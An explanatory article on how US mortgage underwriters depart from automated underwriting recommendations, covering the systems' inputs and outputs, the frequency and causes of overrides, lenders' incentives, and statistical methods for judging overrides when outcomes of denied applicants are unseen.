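# Human Overrides of Automated Credit Decisions in Mortgage Underwriting

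## How is a mortgage application decided, and where can a person overrule the model?

Lenders in the United States run most mortgage applications through an automated underwriting system (AUS), software that uses an applicant's credit record, income, debts, down payment and other data to make a recommendation on the loan. An underwriter, an employee who works separately from the loan officer dealing with the applicant, makes the final credit decision and does not have to follow the recommendation. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation because of the underwriter's own judgement.

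An underwriter who overrides the software to approve a loan may help a creditworthy borrower buy a home, or may make a loan that ends in foreclosure. Overriding it to deny a loan may prevent fraud, or may turn away a family that would have made every payment. The Fair Housing Act has prohibited lenders from discriminating by race since 1968, and the main automated systems do not use race as an input, but an underwriter with discretion can break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

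People sometimes use the phrase "overriding the score" for any of at least six different acts, some of which have little to do with a credit score and some of which involve no personal judgement.

### Whose standards the lender follows

Lenders make most US mortgages through one of three government-related channels, as Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo explain in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created, are the largest channel. They buy mortgages from lenders instead of lending to home buyers themselves, and package the mortgages into securities, which gives the lenders cash to make new loans. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against default and is the main channel for people with small down payments or weaker credit. The Department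 of Veterans Affairs guarantees loans to military families. Banks, credit unions and other institutions hold the remaining mortgages, roughly a fifth of the total.

A lender that plans to sell a loan to Fannie Mae has to make one that Fannie Mae will buy, and a lender that wants FHA insurance has to make one that the FHA will insure. So the buyers and insurers write most of the underwriting standards and also supply the software.

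All of these standards use two ratios. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the loan divided by the value of the property; a high LTV means the borrower has little money in the house. The debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is the borrower's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, divided by monthly income. Before the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set a maximum for each ratio and refused loans that exceeded either. Zhao writes in *Underwriting*, a history of the practice, that the industry called these cutoffs knock-out rules. Underwriters applied them to paper files, and one serious weakness often led to rejection whatever the application's other strengths, according to *Automated Underwriting*, a post on the blog Credit Slips.

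### Where the software came from

Fair Isaac introduced the FICO score in 1989. A credit score is a number used to predict repayment, based on a person's credit-bureau record, and lenders soon found that it improved their forecasts of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began testing statistical models that gave credit scores heavy weight alongside the features of the loan.

Processing delays and concern about discrimination drove the push to put such models into daily use. In 1992 and 1993, the first big wave of refinancing in many years overwhelmed lenders. Borrowers struggled to reach them by phone, and approved loans took two months on average to close, according to *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), a paper by three Freddie Mac employees. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had also drawn policymakers' attention to the possibility that lenders treated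 minority applicants worse than comparable white ones, and calls for more objective underwriting followed.

Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, since renamed Loan Product Advisor, in 1995, and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter followed soon after. The systems met with wariness, and Senator Carol Moseley Braun of Illinois asked both companies for written assurances that they would be good for borrowers. Freddie Mac promised that models built on millions of mortgages would judge risk more accurately than human underwriters and leave less room for subjective and possibly discriminatory assessments. Much of the later research on overrides in effect tests these two claims.

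Lenders adopted automated underwriting before the results were in. Gates and colleagues report that Loan Prospector processed 40,000 loans in 1995 and was handling 40,000 applications a day by late 2003. According to Credit Slips, about two-thirds of home mortgages went through an automated underwriting system by 2002. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were each developing a scorecard for FHA loans when HUD concluded that the FHA needed its own, open to every approved lender. That scorecard, TOTAL (Technology Open To Approved Lenders), went into service in 2004.

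### One application, from first call to final decision

Paul Kovac, an invented applicant, wants to buy a $300,000 house. He has $15,000 to put down, so he needs to borrow $285,000, an LTV of 95 percent. He earns $6,000 a month before tax. The mortgage, with property tax and insurance, would cost him $2,300 a month, and he already pays $310 on a car loan and $90 on credit cards. His DTI is $2,700 over $6,000, or 45 percent.

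Kovac starts with a loan officer, who asks about his needs, checks his credit score and stated income, and suggests a programme. His small down payment and patchy credit record make him a natural candidate for an FHA loan. The loan officer could also discourage him from applying. Kovac would then have filed no application, so counts of denied applications would not include him.

He applies and hands over pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements. The loan officer helps him get the paperwork right but has no say in the credit decision. The lender orders his credit scores and a credit report that merges his files from the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The score the lender uses is 612, on a scale from 300 to 850.

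Someone at the lender then enters the application into an AUS, which returns a recommendation within minutes, along with a list of steps the lender must complete. Fannie Mae's system, for instance, provides both in a findings report. *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) describes this report in the *Selling Guide*, Fannie Mae's rulebook for lenders.

In the slower steps that follow, the lender confirms Kovac's job, pay and savings, and an appraiser values the house. If the facts differ from what the lender entered, the lender generally has to update the data and run the application again. The underwriter then receives the file, with the latest recommendation and supporting documents, and approves or denies the application.

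### What the three systems take in and return

Fannie Mae publishes the list of factors that Desktop Underwriter (DU) uses, but not the algorithm. DU uses the credit report to assess the length and record of the applicant's borrowing, late payments, instalment loans, the share of available card credit in use, foreclosures and bankruptcies, debts in collection and recent applications for credit. A payment 30 days late within the past three months indicates more risk than one from several years ago, and DU ignores medical debts in collection, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025). The main inputs from outside the credit report are LTV, DTI, savings left after closing, the type and length of the loan, the type of property and whether the buyer will live there. For some applicants, DU can also count twelve months of rent payments, or a healthy pattern of money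 moving through a bank account, in their favour.

Unlike the knock-out rules, DU weighs these factors together, so strength on one can offset weakness on another. A large down payment or substantial savings may make up for a high DTI, while several weaknesses together count heavily. Bhutta and colleagues note that Loan Product Advisor (LPA) and TOTAL consider similar factors. None of the three systems may use race, ethnicity or a stand-in for them, such as the applicant's zip code.

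TOTAL is strictly speaking a scorecard that lenders reach through an AUS and not an AUS in its own right, a distinction that HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page draws and that researchers mostly ignore. The three use different words for much the same pair of results:

| System | Loans it serves | Favourable result | Result that calls for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop Underwriter (DU) | Those Fannie Mae buys | Approve/Eligible | Refer with Caution |
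| Loan Product Advisor (LPA) | Those Freddie Mac buys | Accept | Caution |
| TOTAL | Those the FHA insures | Accept | Refer |

DU's two-part label shows whether the risk is acceptable and whether the loan meets the programme's rules, such as those on maximum size. A loan can pass on risk and still be ineligible.

None of the results in the last column is a denial. HUD defines "Refer" as meaning that a qualified underwriter must assess the loan, and it forbids lenders to accept or deny anyone on TOTAL's assessment alone. Freddie Mac, worried that loan officers were treating a Caution as final, told them in *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024) that it "is not rejection". Fannie Mae is stricter, and will not buy a loan as a DU loan if it receives a Refer with Caution, because the risk is too high. Even so, *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) directs the lender to check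 the data, look for information that DU did not have, and consider whether unusual circumstances explain the bad credit. The lender can then underwrite the loan by hand if the type of loan allows it.

The lender has a reason to hesitate before taking that last step. When it sells a loan, it guarantees that the loan met the buyer's rules, and it may have to buy the loan back if that proves false. Fannie Mae waives part of this liability on qualifying loans that DU has approved, but not after a Refer with Caution. A lender that approves such a loan on its own underwriter's judgment therefore carries more of the risk if the underwriter has made a mistake.

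### The credit score and the recommendation

Kovac's credit score of 612 and the recommendation on his loan can conflict. The score describes only his credit record, while the recommendation covers the whole application, including his income, the house and the down payment. The recommendation need not use the score. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) describes scores as "not an integral part of DU's risk assessment", because DU analyses the credit report directly. Freddie Mac tells its lenders that LPA can return an Accept for borrowers who have no score.

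Fannie Mae still requires lenders to order credit scores, from either the classic FICO model or the newer VantageScore 4.0, and adjusts its prices by them. A loan that goes through DU needs no minimum score, but a loan that a person underwrites by hand needs at least 620 if the interest rate is fixed and 640 if it is adjustable, with a few exceptions. If Kovac applied for an ordinary fixed-rate loan to be sold to Fannie Mae, DU could approve him at 612. If DU referred him instead, an underwriter could not approve the loan under the standard rules.

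"The underwriter overrode the score" might therefore mean that she approved someone whose score was below a cutoff, or that she rejected a recommendation that depended little on the score.

### Six ways to a different answer

Suppose TOTAL returns an Accept for Kovac. The underwriter sees in his file that he moved to a new employer four months ago, and she doubts that the job will last. His documents satisfy every rule, but she denies him. This is a *high-side override*, the denial of an applicant whom the model would accept. If instead she calls the employer and learns that he has already left, her denial is different, because the Accept was based on a salary of $6,000 a month that he no longer earns. Bhutta and colleagues give unverified income and a low appraisal as ordinary reasons why loans that pass the AUS still fail. In both cases, new facts have undercut the recommendation, so the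 underwriter can deny the loan without disagreeing with the model.

Some required checks also call for judgement. Fannie Mae requires lenders to look for damaging information that DU did not analyse, such as a foreclosure in the credit report that DU failed to detect, and to investigate further or reach a different decision where the evidence warrants it. The lender still has to judge whether a contradiction in the file is serious enough to matter.

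Now suppose TOTAL returns a Refer. The loan goes to *manual underwriting*, a full human assessment under written guidelines. The underwriter reviews Kovac's credit history, income, savings and debts, and has to document her reasoning. She finds that his late payments all fall within one spring, when he was in hospital, and that he has paid on time ever since. She approves the loan. This is a *low-side override*, the approval of an applicant whom the model would not accept. The term "override" is slightly awkward here because the FHA's own system referred the loan for human review, but the loan exists because of a person's judgement. If she had denied him after the same review, her decision would have been in line with the model's result.

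Manual underwriting gives the underwriter less freedom than the name might suggest. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) requires an underwriter who approves a loan with debt ratios above the benchmarks to record and document the strengths that justify it, and to sign for the decision under her own identifier rather than that of the automated underwriting system. Freddie Mac's *Underwriting Reminders for LPA Caution Risk Class Mortgages* is stricter with applicants. If the lender cannot document circumstances that explain the bad credit, it must attribute it to financial mismanagement, even if the applicant's explanation is true.

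The same 2013 letter created a *required downgrade*, which sends an application to manual underwriting even though the model accepts it. From April 2013 the FHA required human review of any loan where the borrower's score was below 620 and the DTI was above 43 percent. Kovac, at 612 and 45 percent, meets both conditions. HUD expected to reprogram TOTAL to return a Refer for such loans, but if it still returned an Accept, the lender had to change it to a Refer by hand. That change follows a rule and involves no judgement by the lender. Kovac's underwriter exercises her judgement afterwards, and if she approves him, she reaches the same result as the model's original Accept. The FHA later dropped this rule and then restored part of it. Other triggers for a downgrade include credit report errors and eligibility problems.

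*Correcting an input* and running the application again is the least conspicuous of the six. Suppose Kovac paid off his car last month but his credit report still shows the loan. Without the $310 payment, his debts fall to $2,390 a month and his DTI to just under 40 percent. The lender documents the payoff and resubmits the application, and a Refer becomes an Accept. The correction changes the result without overruling the model. Fannie Mae prefers this remedy for a faulty credit report, but its *Selling Guide* allows manual underwriting when there is no time to get the record corrected.

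Lenders can also change the loan itself. LPA returns messages indicating which change might turn a Caution into an Accept, such as another $25,100 of down payment in one of Freddie Mac's worked examples. If the borrower can find the money, the lender reduces the loan and resubmits. Other changes might include adding a second source of income, paying down a debt, or supplying a year of bank records. This is legitimate and often good for the borrower. It also means that people shape the recommendation before anyone can override it, and that a loan officer's effort can determine whether a file ever reaches an Accept. The process can also be abused, because a false income figure entered into an AUS yields a worthless recommendation.

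That leaves the *overlay*, a lender's standing rule that is stricter than the AUS and applies to every applicant. If Kovac's lender takes no FHA borrower with a score below 640, his 612 disqualifies him even if the AUS returns an Accept, and the underwriter's opinion of him doesn't matter. Lenders adopt overlays partly because they fear having to take back loans that go bad or being sued over them, even where a government programme nominally carries the credit risk. Some overlays rule out human review altogether. For one set of Freddie Mac loans, the mortgage lender UHM requires an Accept from LPA and permits no manual underwriting. At a lender with that policy, the underwriter cannot override a Caution, despite what Freddie Mac tells loan officers about redirection, and the applicant's best hope is better inputs or a different lender.

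Overlays also make the evidence harder to interpret. Since 2018 most lenders have had to report to the federal government both the AUS result and their own decision on each application. A denial after an Accept looks much the same in those two fields whether the underwriter distrusted Kovac's new job, could not verify his pay or was applying a company rule about scores. Bhutta and colleagues, who used the confidential version of these records, had to estimate the role of overlays by comparing applicants with similar scores, DTIs and LTVs, but they could not observe some things lenders consider, such as cash reserves.

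## How often do lenders depart from the recommendation, and why?

Lenders and the automated underwriting system reached different results on about one mortgage application in eleven in 2018 and 2019, according to a 2025 study by Bhutta and colleagues in the *Journal of Finance*. The study used the confidential version of the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). In most of the disagreements, the lender denied an applicant whom the software had accepted. Only some of the disagreements were overrides, and the records do not show how many.

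### The size of the disagreement

The records for the two years include nearly 15 million applications on which a lender made a decision. Bhutta and colleagues kept about 9 million applications for 30-year fixed-rate loans to buy or refinance an owner-occupied home, all of which went through DU, LPA or TOTAL. They left out loans too large for the government-related channels. Lenders denied 10 percent of the 9 million, the AUS did not accept 6 percent, and the lender's decision differed from the AUS recommendation on 9 percent.

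Those three percentages are enough to split the disagreements by direction. Let *a* be the share that the AUS accepted and the lender denied, *b* the share that the AUS did not accept and the lender approved, and *c* the share that both turned down. Then *a* + *c* = 10, *b* + *c* = 6 and *a* + *b* = 9, which gives *a* = 6.5, *b* = 2.5 and *c* = 3.5. Lenders therefore approved about 42 percent (2.5/6) of the applications that the AUS did not accept.

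Rounding could shift this result a good deal. Each published percentage may be off by half a point, so *a* could be anything from 5.75 to 7.25 and *b* anything from 1.75 to 3.25. The share of non-accepts that lenders approved could then be as low as 32 percent or as high as 50. Fortunately, an appendix to the study reports lenders' denial rates separately for the two groups, on a very slightly smaller sample: 6.9 percent of 8,372,025 accepted applications and 60.4 percent of 572,131 others. Multiplying these out gives the following counts, to the nearest thousand:

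| | Lender approved | Lender denied |
|---|---|---|
| AUS accepted | 7,794,000 (87.1%) | 578,000 (6.5%) |
| AUS did not accept | 227,000 (2.5%) | 346,000 (3.9%) |

So lenders approved 39.6 percent of the applications that the AUS did not accept, or roughly two in five.

In this sample, denials after an Accept outnumbered approvals after a non-accept by about five to two and made up 63 percent of all denials. These counts alone don't show that lenders lean towards refusal, because the AUS accepted 94 percent of applications, leaving far more Accepts to reverse. Lenders reversed 7 percent of the Accepts and 40 percent of the other recommendations.

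*The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* (Frame, Huang and colleagues, 2021) covers the same years but sorts completed home-purchase applications by the exact result code that the AUS returned. About 86 percent had codes that led to approval more than 90 percent of the time. Lenders approved 70.3 percent of the rest, a broader group than the non-accepts in the table. The AUS result therefore nearly determines the outcome for most home buyers, and lenders use discretion mainly on the remaining seventh or so of applications.

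Nobody appears to have published a comparable disagreement rate for any later year. The public HMDA data omit the AUS recommendation, so only researchers with access to the confidential file can calculate one. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* uses confidential records up to 2020, and Dimova's *The Case of Missing Mortgages* covers 2018 to 2023, but both are about differences in denial rates between groups of borrowers. The trade publisher Inside Mortgage Finance sells *GSE Automated Underwriting Trends* (2024), which tabulates lenders' decisions on loans that went through DU and LPA in 2023. The 9 percent figure therefore describes the market just before the pandemic. The software has changed since then (DU has begun counting rent payments, for instance), and the current rate could be higher or lower.

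### Disagreement without an override

The industry uses "override" loosely. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), a guide for bank compliance staff, applies the word to any decision that differs from the algorithm's. By that definition all 578,000 denials in the table are high-side overrides. If the word means that a person's judgement prevailed over the model's, the number is smaller, and two equations in Bhutta and colleagues help explain why:

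AUS result = g(X, u)

Lender *i*'s decision = hᵢ(X\*, u, w, r) + e

In the first equation, X stands for facts that appear in the HMDA records, such as credit score, DTI and LTV, and u for facts that the AUS receives but the records omit, such as cash reserves. The function g is a fixed formula, so two identical applications always get the same recommendation. The lender starts from much the same facts, but its decision can come out differently for five reasons:

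| What differs | Example | Is it an override? |
|---|---|---|
| The lender has its own standard (hᵢ instead of g) | A company rule bars scores below 640, or an underwriter forgives an old run of late payments | Only if someone decides the individual case |
| Checking has changed the facts (X\* instead of X) | The employer confirms a lower salary than the applicant stated | No |
| The lender knows something the AUS does not consider (w) | The underwriter doubts that a new job will last | Usually |
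| The lender takes account of race (r) | An underwriter forgives a late payment for a white applicant only | Yes, and an illegal one |
| Someone makes a mistake (e) | An underwriter misreads a bank statement | Not a deliberate one |

Low appraisals count as changed facts. If Paul Kovac's $300,000 house is appraised at $280,000, his $285,000 loan exceeds the value of the property, and the Accept he received no longer applies because it was based on the higher value.

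Eligibility accounts for some of the disagreements in the other direction. Bhutta and colleagues counted as an "AUS denial" any application that did not receive an accept/eligible result or its equivalent. That includes DU's Approve/Ineligible, where the only obstacle is a programme rule. A bank that gets this result might decide that the rule does not matter to it and keep the loan on its own books. The loan would then count among the 227,000 approvals even though the bank agreed with DU's assessment of the borrower. According to Fannie Mae's *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2015), DU does not account for any extra risk connected with the reason for ineligibility, so the lender has to assess that itself. Banks used an AUS for 77 percent of the loans they kept, and about nine in ten of the loans assessed this way had a favourable result.

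Lenders must also report a reason for each denial, but that reason may not show why they departed from the recommendation. The standard reasons are credit history, DTI, collateral, insufficient cash, employment history, mortgage insurance, unverifiable information and an incomplete application, and a lender can write in another. A lender that marks "credit history" after an Accept may have applied an overlay on scores, found a foreclosure that DU missed, or relied on an underwriter's general impression of the file. The rule requires only one reason even when several contributed, and Bhutta and colleagues could not check whether the reported reasons were true.

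Bhutta and colleagues modelled lenders' decisions using the credit score, DTI, LTV, income, loan size, county, month and identity of the lender. These accounted for 57 percent of the variation in decisions on applications that the AUS had not accepted, but only 24 percent on those it had. Part of that gap is mechanical, because rare events are harder to predict and a model with so many variables can fit a small sample partly by chance. Even so, overlays on scores and ratios cannot be the main explanation for denials after an Accept. Most of the variation must come from things the records leave out, including failed verification, appraisals, savings, human judgement and error.

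The World Bank paper *Disparities in consumer credit*, by Jiang, Liu and Lee, linked applications to the loan officers who handled them. It found that among similar applications to the same lender, the chance of rejection depended on which loan officer had the file. Loan officers do not make the credit decision, so some of this effect probably comes from how well they prepare applications rather than from anyone overruling a model.

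### Differences between lenders

An applicant's chances depend heavily on the lender. Bhutta and colleagues estimated how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by comparing its decisions on white applicants with the market average, after allowing for the AUS result and the recorded risk factors. They used only white applicants so that any discrimination would not distort the measure. An applicant at a lender in the strictest third was about 13 percentage points more likely to be denied than a similar applicant at one in the most lenient third, a large difference given that lenders denied only 8 percent of white applicants overall.

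Strict lenders do not appear to attract worse applicants. White applicants to the strictest third of lenders had an average credit score of 718, against 712 at the most lenient third, and were borrowing a smaller share of the home's value. The AUS uses the same formula for every lender and includes information missing from the HMDA records. It did not turn down unusually many of the strict lenders' applicants, as it would have if they had weaknesses that those records omit.

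Bhutta and colleagues interpret strictness as the effect of overlays, including some on factors the researchers could not observe, such as cash reserves. That is plausible, but a lender would also appear strict if it was slow to collect documents and denied applicants whose files were never completed. In either case, much of the disagreement with the AUS comes from company practice, which an applicant could avoid by going to a different company.

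### Who pays when the loan goes bad

A lender may refuse a loan that Fannie Mae is willing to buy or the FHA to insure, because selling or insuring a loan does not remove all of the lender's risk. If a loan breaches the lender's guarantees about it, which the industry calls representations and warranties, Fannie Mae can demand that the lender buy the loan back or cover the loss.

The threat decreases with time. Fannie Mae's *Enforcement Relief for Breaches of Certain Representations and Warranties* (2025) frees the lender from most underwriting claims on an ordinary loan after 36 monthly payments, provided that the borrower was 30 days late no more than twice, was never 60 days late and is up to date at the end of that period. The lender gets the same relief if Fannie Mae reviews the full loan file and finds it satisfactory. For the life of the loan, the lender remains responsible for misstatements,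 inaccurate data and breaches of the law. A lender therefore has most to fear from a borrower who defaults in the first three years.

Under Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025), a lender with an Approve/Eligible recommendation from DU does not have to vouch for the borrower's creditworthiness, as long as the data are complete, accurate and properly verified. The waiver does not cover the value or condition of the house, and it excludes government loans run through DU. For the loans it covers, it removes much of the reason to depart from DU's recommendation on credit risk alone.

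But the waiver also gives lenders a reason to worry about anything unusual in a file. Under Fannie Mae's *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015), the protection lapses if the lender's required search of the file turns up information that DU did not receive or that contradicts what it received. An underwriter who notices an unexplained deposit in a bank statement cannot ignore it and rely on the Approve. She can either spend time investigating it and accept some risk of being wrong, or deny the loan.

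A hypothetical example shows how lopsided that choice can be. Suppose the lender would earn $5,000 by making and selling a loan, but would lose $60,000 if the borrower defaulted and the buyer sent the loan back. Counting only the lender's profit, and not the value of the house to the family, the lender breaks even when the chance of that loss is one in thirteen. If the underwriter thinks the chance is one in ten, denying the loan is the more profitable decision, even though nine in ten such borrowers would cause the lender no trouble.

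Lenders and underwriters have other reasons to be cautious. A lender that continues to collect the payments after selling a loan has to pursue late borrowers and sometimes manage a foreclosure, which takes far more work than processing payments that arrive on time. An underwriter may also worry about her own record, because a bad loan can be traced back to her, while nobody finds out whether an applicant she denied would have paid.

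All of this makes high-side overrides more attractive than low-side ones. However, each needless denial gives a competitor a fee the lender could have earned. That must restrain lenders to some extent, though none of these studies measures how much.

### Whether stricter lenders make better loans

If strict lenders were turning people away for no good reason, their loans should perform no better than anyone else's. Bhutta and colleagues tested this with data from Ginnie Mae, the government corporation that guarantees securities made up mostly of FHA and VA loans. They used 48 institutions that had made at least three quarters of the loans they put into these securities and had put most of their own FHA and VA loans into them, so that the results would reflect each lender's own underwriting. They then compared each lender's strictness with the share of its loans that fell at least 60 days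 behind within a year.

The stricter lenders had fewer delinquencies, partly because their borrowers had better scores and ratios. A weaker relationship remained after Bhutta and colleagues adjusted for credit score, DTI and LTV. It also held among the 23 institutions that met a tighter, 90 percent version of the test. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Banks' Tighter Underwriting Linked with an Increase in Denial Rates, Lower Delinquencies* reports a similar finding from a paper by the Treasury Department's Office of Financial Research, which matched individual banks' confidential survey answers about their lending standards with HMDA data.

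The Ginnie Mae result is good evidence that strict lenders screen for real risks that the main risk factors do not capture, such as thin savings. A lender that denied people at random would not end up with better loans than its borrowers' scores and ratios predict. But the result compares companies, so it cannot separate the effect of a sound written rule about reserves from that of individual underwriters' good judgement. The adjustment also leaves out location, which matters because the first year of many 2019 loans overlapped with the pandemic, when borrowers in some places lost work for reasons no underwriter could have foreseen.

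The result also does not show that the extra denials were worth it. It covers only loans that lenders made, and a lender can cut its delinquencies by refusing ten reliable borrowers to avoid one who would fall behind. Bhutta and colleagues note that tighter standards may not be fully justified where the government carries most of the credit risk. The FHA charges premiums to insure risky loans, and a lender that refuses them may be protecting itself at the expense of the people the programme is meant to serve.

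Some extra denials seem to turn away borrowers without making the remaining loans any safer. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications* describes research by Jiang, Lee and Maingi comparing loan officers based in the borrower's county with those working elsewhere. Remote officers rejected 5.6 percent of home purchase applications, while local officers rejected 3.6 percent. In the researchers' model, having a local officer accounts for 0.64 of a percentage point, so most of the raw gap has other causes. Yet the loans handled locally defaulted at a similar or slightly lower rate.

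## How can anyone tell whether an override was right?

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but it can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for cases selected by the people whose judgement is being tested. As a result, low-side overrides (approving applicants the system would decline) are fairly easy to check, while high-side overrides (declining applicants the system would approve) are very hard to check.

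Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. The model accepts 900 and refers 100. The underwriters deny 50 of the applicants the model accepted, approve 40 of those it referred, and otherwise go along with it. Some years later the lender's records look like this:

| | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted, underwriter approved | 850 | 17 (2%) |
| Model referred, underwriter approved (low-side override) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
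| Model accepted, underwriter denied (high-side override) | 50 | Unknown |
| Model referred, underwriter denied | 60 | Unknown |

Borrowers defaulted on four of the 40 loans made through low-side overrides and repaid the other 36. Anyone who knows what a default costs can decide whether those overrides were worthwhile.

The 50 applicants declined in high-side overrides never received loans, so the lender's records cannot show whether its underwriters did better than the model. If only one of those applicants would have defaulted, following the model throughout would have produced 18 defaults on 900 loans, or 2.0 percent, compared with the lender's actual 21 on 890, or 2.4 percent, and the underwriters did harm. If 20 would have defaulted, the model's rate would have been 4.1 percent, and the underwriters saved the lender a lot of money.

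D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student while advising a company on small loans. When the model was stricter than the human loan officers, repayment records showed whether the model or the officers had been right. When it was more lenient, the officers had denied the loan, so there was no repayment record to check. He also points out that a bad loan loses the lender money, while a needless denial mostly harms the applicant, so the mistakes a lender can see are largely the ones that lose it money.

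In 2018 and 2019, lenders approved 7,794,000 of the applications that the AUS accepted and denied 578,000. Suppose 2 percent of the approved borrowers default. The default rate among everyone the AUS accepted could then be anywhere from 1.9 percent, if none of the denied applicants would have defaulted, to 8.8 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but repayment records alone can't rule out either one, because they cover only approved borrowers.

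Even when a loan's outcome is known, it proves little about whether the override was right. An underwriter who approves twenty borrowers, each with a 5 percent chance of default, should expect one to default, and all twenty decisions may still have been sensible. So researchers assess overrides in groups.

### Average and marginal borrowers

A lender's default rate is not a safe guide to whether its overrides were right, because it is an average over all of the lender's borrowers, and overrides mostly concern the few near the line between approval and denial. A low default rate doesn't reliably show that the underwriters know what they are doing, even if it is close to zero, and nor does a rate that low reliably show that the lender is turning away good borrowers.

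Suppose a lender approves the 800 safest of 1,000 applicants, and eight of them (1 percent) default. It then relaxes its standards and approves another 100, of whom nine default. The overall default rate rises only to 1.9 percent (17 of 900), but the rate among the added borrowers is 9 percent. The lender in the earlier example broke even at one default in thirteen, or about 7.7 percent. By that standard, this lender is losing money on the added loans, even though its overall default rate is far below the break-even rate.

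The same confusion can make underwriters look worse than they are. In the table above, loans approved through low-side overrides defaulted five times as often as ordinary loans. That comparison is misleading because the underwriters were choosing from people the model had referred, not from ordinary applicants. If 25 percent of those 100 people would have defaulted, the underwriters did well to find 40 with a default rate of 10 percent.

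An underwriter who approves fewer people will usually have fewer defaults, even if she is no better than her colleagues at judging who will repay. So a fair test compares how well a person and a model pick borrowers at the same approval rate.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The most direct way to avoid missing outcomes is to have people and the model rate the same loans, all of which the lender then makes. This sample still excludes anyone the lender turned away earlier. Researchers can also study rule changes. *Algorithmic Underwriting*, by Gao, Yi and Zhang, uses the FHA's 2016 decision to stop requiring human review of certain risky applications. Lenders can also run experiments, either by approving some applicants they would normally refuse or by varying the information staff see.

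D'Amour, discussing a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that an experiment of the second kind can measure whether a model's advice improves underwriters' decisions, but can give only a range for how the model would perform alone. Suppose a lender shows its underwriters the model's recommendation on a random half of applications and hides it on the rest. Both halves contain about the same number of applicants who would default, so if fewer of them appear among one half's approved loans, more must be among its denials. The lender can therefore compare the underwriters' decisions with and without the advice. It can't measure the model's own performance as precisely, because the model may approve applicants whom the underwriters deny in both cases.

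The remaining method can be used without an experiment in any office that assigns cases more or less at random to decision-makers, some of whom are more lenient than others. Its best-known use is in bail hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) examined 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges there are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, so the decision is almost purely a forecast. The researchers trained an algorithm to make the same forecast from the defendant's age, current charge and record.

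The data for testing the algorithm had the usual gap, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. But cases went to whichever judge was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Kleinberg and colleagues took the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes were all known, and used the algorithm to select more of them for jail, in order of predicted risk. They then compared the results with those of the stricter judges, whose additional jailings cut missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Using the algorithm could have cut them by 20.1 percent with the same number of additional jailings, or matched the judges' reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants.

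In a mortgage office, the equivalent test would compare an underwriter who approves 95 applicants in 100 with a stricter colleague who approves 85. The lender would use the model to select ten of the first underwriter's 95 loans to refuse. If those ten include more defaulters than the ten extra applicants the colleague turns down, the colleague is refusing the wrong people. A lender that sends its hardest files to its most experienced underwriters could not run this test, because the two underwriters would not be seeing similar applicants.

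The method can test decisions only up to the leniency of the most lenient decision-maker. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to guess how people whom even lenient judges jailed would have behaved, based on similar defendants whom judges had released. In their most quoted results, they estimated that the algorithm would lead to 24.7 percent fewer missed court dates at the same release rate, or 41.8 percent fewer people in jail with no more missed dates. Because judges may have jailed some people for reasons missing from the data, they repeated the exercise under harsher assumptions, and the results held up fairly well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, singles out this check.

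Statisticians are still working on this problem. When the decision-maker sees things that the records omit, the methods in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) give a range of possible answers for certain measures of error. A single answer requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision-maker's choice was unrelated to the outcome. In underwriting, that amounts to assuming that the underwriter knows nothing useful beyond the file, which is often what is in dispute.

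### When a disagreement is a mistake

An underwriter who disagrees with the model can always reply that she had information the model lacked, or that she had a different goal. Rambachan (2022) shows in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that researchers cannot refute this defence without making assumptions. If every recorded fact about a person might affect what the decision-maker wants, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, no pattern of decisions can prove an error.

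Errors can be detected if some of the facts matter to the decision-maker only because they help predict the outcome, and if there is some limit on what the missing outcomes could be.

Suppose a lender assigns applications to two underwriters at random. Among 100 self-employed applicants with strong credit, the lenient underwriter approves 95, and three default. Even if all five she denied would have defaulted, at most eight in 100 such applicants would default. The strict underwriter approves only 40 of her 100, and one defaults, so at most seven of the 60 she denied, or about 12 percent, would have defaulted. Suppose also that the strict underwriter approves salaried applicants with weak credit, and they default at 15 percent. If she cares about default equally in both groups, and the numbers are large enough to rule out luck, she has ranked the two groups wrongly. Private knowledge about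 individual applicants could not justify her ranking, because even the highest possible default rate among the self-employed applicants she denied is lower than the actual rate among the salaried applicants she approved.

Rambachan applied this kind of test to individual New York judges and found that at least 20 percent made systematic errors, mostly about defendants with very high or very low risk. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases never made outcomes worse, and by some measures improved them by up to 20 percent. Replacing the judges entirely was riskier, because it could make outcomes up to 25 percent worse in the least favourable case, depending on how one weighs jailing people against missed court dates.

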